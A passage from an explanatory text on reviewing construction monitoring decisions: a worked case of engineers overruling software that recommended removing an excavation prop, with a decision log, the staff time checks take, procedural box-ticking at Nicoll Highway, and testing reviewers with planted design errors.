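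A second engineer receives the readings and two unlabelled options, to remove P7 now or to wait for the floor. He calculates that removing P7 would shift its remaining 150 kilonewtons to its two neighbours. Each would carry 825 kilonewtons if they shared it equally, above the trigger level of 800. He recommends waiting.

The designer refuses to approve the removal of prop P7, and the crew refits its packing and tightens it. Six days later, tests show that the floor is strong enough. The designer predicts that removing P7 will now add no more than 50 kilonewtons to either neighbouring prop. The crew uses a jack to release a quarter of P7's load at a time, and will restore the load if either neighbour gains more than 100 kilonewtons or the walls move more than 2 mm. The forces stay within the prediction, so the crew takes P7 out.

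**What they record:**

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Remove P7 today; software version and sensor data attached |
| First judgement | Keep P7 until the floor is strong enough |
| Source of the disagreement | Missing fact: loose packing |
| Decision | Designer refused removal; crew refitted the packing |
| Outcome | Removed six days later; forces within prediction |
| Change to make | Warn when a prop's force is low but the walls are moving together |

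Whoever writes the log shouldn't claim that the site engineer prevented a collapse, because nobody knows whether one would have happened. They can record that the software misinterpreted a loose prop. If the walls hadn't moved and the neighbouring props had also been lightly loaded, the software might well have been right. The designer could then have checked the wall without P7 and perhaps approved removing the prop that afternoon.

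### Time and box-ticking

Sorting disagreements by consequence greatly reduces the staff time needed to settle them. If 100 disagreements each needed eight hours of staff time, they would take 800 hours. If instead 80 were minor and took five minutes each, 15 took an hour each, and only 5 needed the full eight hours, the total would be about 62 hours. The firm still has to include that time in its prices and schedules, or people will skip the checks when they are busy.

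It is harder to prevent people from following a procedure without thinking. At Nicoll Highway, the project had instruments, review levels and back analyses, but the Singapore Government summary describes the interpretation of the data as "perfunctory". After the collapse, Singapore tightened its procedures, with independent checks of temporary works and separate limits for each stage of digging. An extra check only helps if the checker can recognise a bad result, and years later Endicott still found people making similar mistakes, including engineers who didn't understand the results of their own computer models.

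A firm can test whether its reviewers catch errors by giving them some designs with known errors and counting how many they find, while making sure no one builds from those designs. If a reviewer has approved 200 designs in a row, or the same reason appears word for word in ten log entries, someone should ask why. A check that never changes a decision may be unnecessary, and dropping it would leave more time for the others. The firm should test it with a planted error first, though, because a check that is rarely needed can still be worth keeping if it protects against a collapse.
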